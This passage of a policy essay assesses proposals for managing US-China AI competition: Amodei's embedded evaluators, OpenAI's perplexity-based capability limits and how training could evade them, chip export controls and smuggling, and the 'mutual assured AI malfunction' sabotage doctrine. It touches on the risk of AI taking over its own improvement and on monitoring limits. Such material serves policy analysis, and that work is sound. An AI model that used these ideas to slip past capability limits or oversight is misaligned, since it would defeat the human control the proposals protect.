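Amodei's critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks it helps Beijing and agrees with Trump that winning matters most. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, welcomes the evaluators but objects that Amodei inflames relations with China, whose help on safety America needs most. Shultz adds that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers are careless, and that American developers have had plenty of trouble with their own models. Anthropic does have some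 evidence, since few Chinese laboratories have published safety tests, but the point about American developers is fair. In a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser considers it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger".

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is in. A lead in models can be longer than a lead in their use, so the slowdown Amodei would allow depends on which lead he means. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of treating AI as uncontrollable in general but as an obedient weapon in Chinese hands. This criticism seems less fair, because the passage it targets mentions both dangers.

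Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, focuses on the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can impose fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. The evaluators would earn far less than the engineers they work beside and might soon apply for the same jobs.

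Amodei partly answered this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He proposes legislation that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits, pacing of the frontier, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and he wants coordination with China while America keeps its export controls. But Congress can't place evaluators in Chinese laboratories, so Washington wouldn't learn from this legislation what those laboratories were doing.

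A Chinese analysis, from Fudan University, of an earlier Anthropic report on a conditional pause similarly argues that such a pause would work only if laboratories in several countries stopped together under effective verification, so both powers would have to take part. The analysis also treats the proposal as part of a safety narrative Anthropic has been building for years, which suggests that at least some Chinese readers see it as positioning by the company as well as an expression of concern.

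On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

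OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means a better model. Suppose a model gave the next four words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The model's perplexity is the inverse, 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

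A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would not cover every way of making a model more capable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can do so without improving its text prediction. A laboratory close to the limit would have a reason to do more of this training, so it might comply while the abilities that worry a defence ministry kept growing.

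Anyone can test the perplexity of an open-weight model, so under this measure outsiders could check China's published models more easily than America's closed ones. Neither state could check a model that the other kept secret. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

### Chip export controls

A state can hold a rival back without the rival's consent. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. It usually refused to grant these licences. The policy relies on a few companies being very hard to replace. Nvidia designs the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Japan and the Netherlands added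 restrictions of their own in 2023.

Washington has often changed its rules on selling AI chips to China. The first version limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800, which did this more slowly, for the Chinese market. The Commerce Department banned sales of the H800 to China a year later, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which was more powerful than any chip it could legally sell there at the time, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

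Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting that access, but some Chinese developers have agreed that the chips are important. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

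The first evidence against the controls is the quality of Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind leading models was growing four to five times a year. At that rate, a country with a fifth of America's computing power would be 12 to 14 months behind if only computing power mattered. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months. The comparison is rough because a country's total computing power is not the same as the power behind its largest model. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers make up for about half of their shortage through means such as distillation, rented data centres abroad and better methods.

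Smuggling helps them too. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips had reached China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. Smugglers set up new front companies faster than American officials can blacklist them. TSMC also made many chips that ended up with Huawei, in breach of the rules.

The chip controls probably limit how much China can use AI more than they limit the quality of its models. China can distil a model, but it still needs chips to run it. A ministry that wanted to search an enemy's networks with 100,000 copies of a hacking model would need enough hardware to run them all at once. If so, a modest gap in test scores can accompany a much larger gap in what each side could do in the first week of a war.

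Chinese officials see the controls as an attempt to hold their country down. In October 2022 the foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". Chinese officials can cite Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, who had said a few weeks earlier that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins, and argues that the contest will have many losers. In the models of racing, a state cuts more corners when it expects to lose everything by coming second, and the controls give Beijing a reason to expect such a loss.

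Beijing has responded to US export controls by building its own chip supply. It also restricted exports of gallium, a metal used in some chips, and in 2025 discouraged its companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed. A separate Chinese supply could later make an agreement on AI limits harder to verify. As long as TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips, inspectors can count them at one company. If Huawei and its partners make China's chips at home, the count will depend on Chinese records. Amodei wants both export controls and coordination with China, but the longer the controls push China to make its own chips, the less inspectors will be able to verify. Selling China some chips in exchange for inspections might help inspectors keep track, but it would shrink the US lead.

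Third states have no say in these decisions. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew it in May. This showed governments planning data centres that Washington could change the limits on their chip purchases twice in five months.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

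The last policy leaves the rival's purchases alone and threatens the project itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the AI company Scale AI. Their argument runs as follows:

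1. One state's AI project comes close to giving it dominance over the others.
2. A rival's intelligence services notice.
3. The rival sees that it loses either way. If the first state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, the rival is at its mercy.
4. The rival therefore damages the project, perhaps with a covert cyberattack that spoils the training, or in the extreme with an attack on the data centre.
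5. The first state foresees all this and doesn't make the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They worry mainly about what they call a strategic monopoly, in which AI would upset the nuclear balance and leave one state in complete control. A lesser lead, which they call subnuclear dominance, would leave nuclear deterrence intact. They would combine the threat with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, for instance by tracking where advanced chips are. Washington and Beijing could share that aim, unlike the aim of keeping chips from each other.

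Sabotage is less like nuclear deterrence than the name suggests. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, and the threat of it can deter even if carrying it out would save nobody. Sabotage protects a state only if it succeeds before the danger arrives.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival would lose 100 if the leader's project brought a strategic monopoly, and that sabotage has an 80 percent chance of preventing this. The rival would lose 5 by carrying out the sabotage and would run a 10 percent chance of a war in which it lost 150, so its expected loss from sabotage is 20. Sabotage is therefore worthwhile for the rival if it thinks the project has more than a 25 percent chance of bringing a monopoly. If sabotage would only delay the project and save the rival half as much, that threshold rises to 50 percent. The leader can't see the rival's estimates. If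 it thinks the threshold is 50 percent when it is really 25, it may continue a project with a 40 percent chance of bringing a monopoly and be attacked while it still believes it is safe.

The threat of sabotage can deter a project only if the rival can see the project. A large data centre is easy to photograph from space, but the photograph doesn't show what the chips are doing. If the decisive step were a better training method, or AI taking over AI research, it could happen on chips that had been running for years. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their data centres more transparent, but that would need much the same tools as verifying an agreement. Governments that have given up on inspections therefore can't really rely on the threat of sabotage instead.

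The rival must also be able to reach its target and do lasting damage. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the developer may have a copy of the model elsewhere and other data centres to run it on. Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. If AI developers reacted as Iraq did, sabotage would make their next project harder to find.

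Both sides would also have to keep the damage from turning into a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear ladders of escalation, so that each side knows what response to expect, and data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Unlike the victims of Stuxnet and the 1981 raid, China and the United States have nuclear weapons. A president who lost the country's largest data centres to an unexplained attack might wonder whether a larger attack was coming. Differing norms would add to the danger. If the victim let software answer cyberattacks without human approval, a quiet act of sabotage could bring a counterattack within seconds.

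Other critics doubt that anyone could say when sabotage was justified. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work, and the lack of a clear line is a large part of the difficulty. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a bid for dominance looks much like a company training its next product. A rival might act too late if it waited for proof, or attack an ordinary commercial project if it didn't. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting.

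The threat of sabotage also extends to third countries. American companies run data centres in the Gulf and South-East Asia, and a saboteur might prefer to attack one of those rather than one on American soil. A government that hosts a data centre for the investment could therefore take on some of the risk of a race between other countries.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the analogy with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper appeared. In 2026, Mueller and David Frelinger proposed a "rideout" strategy, meant to reduce the instability by making a country better able to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do. In the example above, if preparation halved what China stood to lose from an American monopoly, its threshold for striking would rise from 25 to 50 percent. China would have to make most of those preparations itself, but the United States could make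 similar ones and have less reason to attack a Chinese project.

Protecting hospitals, power grids and nuclear forces against AI-enabled attack makes a rival's success less threatening, but hardening a data centre makes sabotage less likely to work and so weakens the threat meant to restrain its owner. For Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to last, both governments would have to deliberately leave their most valuable computers open to attack, and the companies that own the American ones would have to agree.
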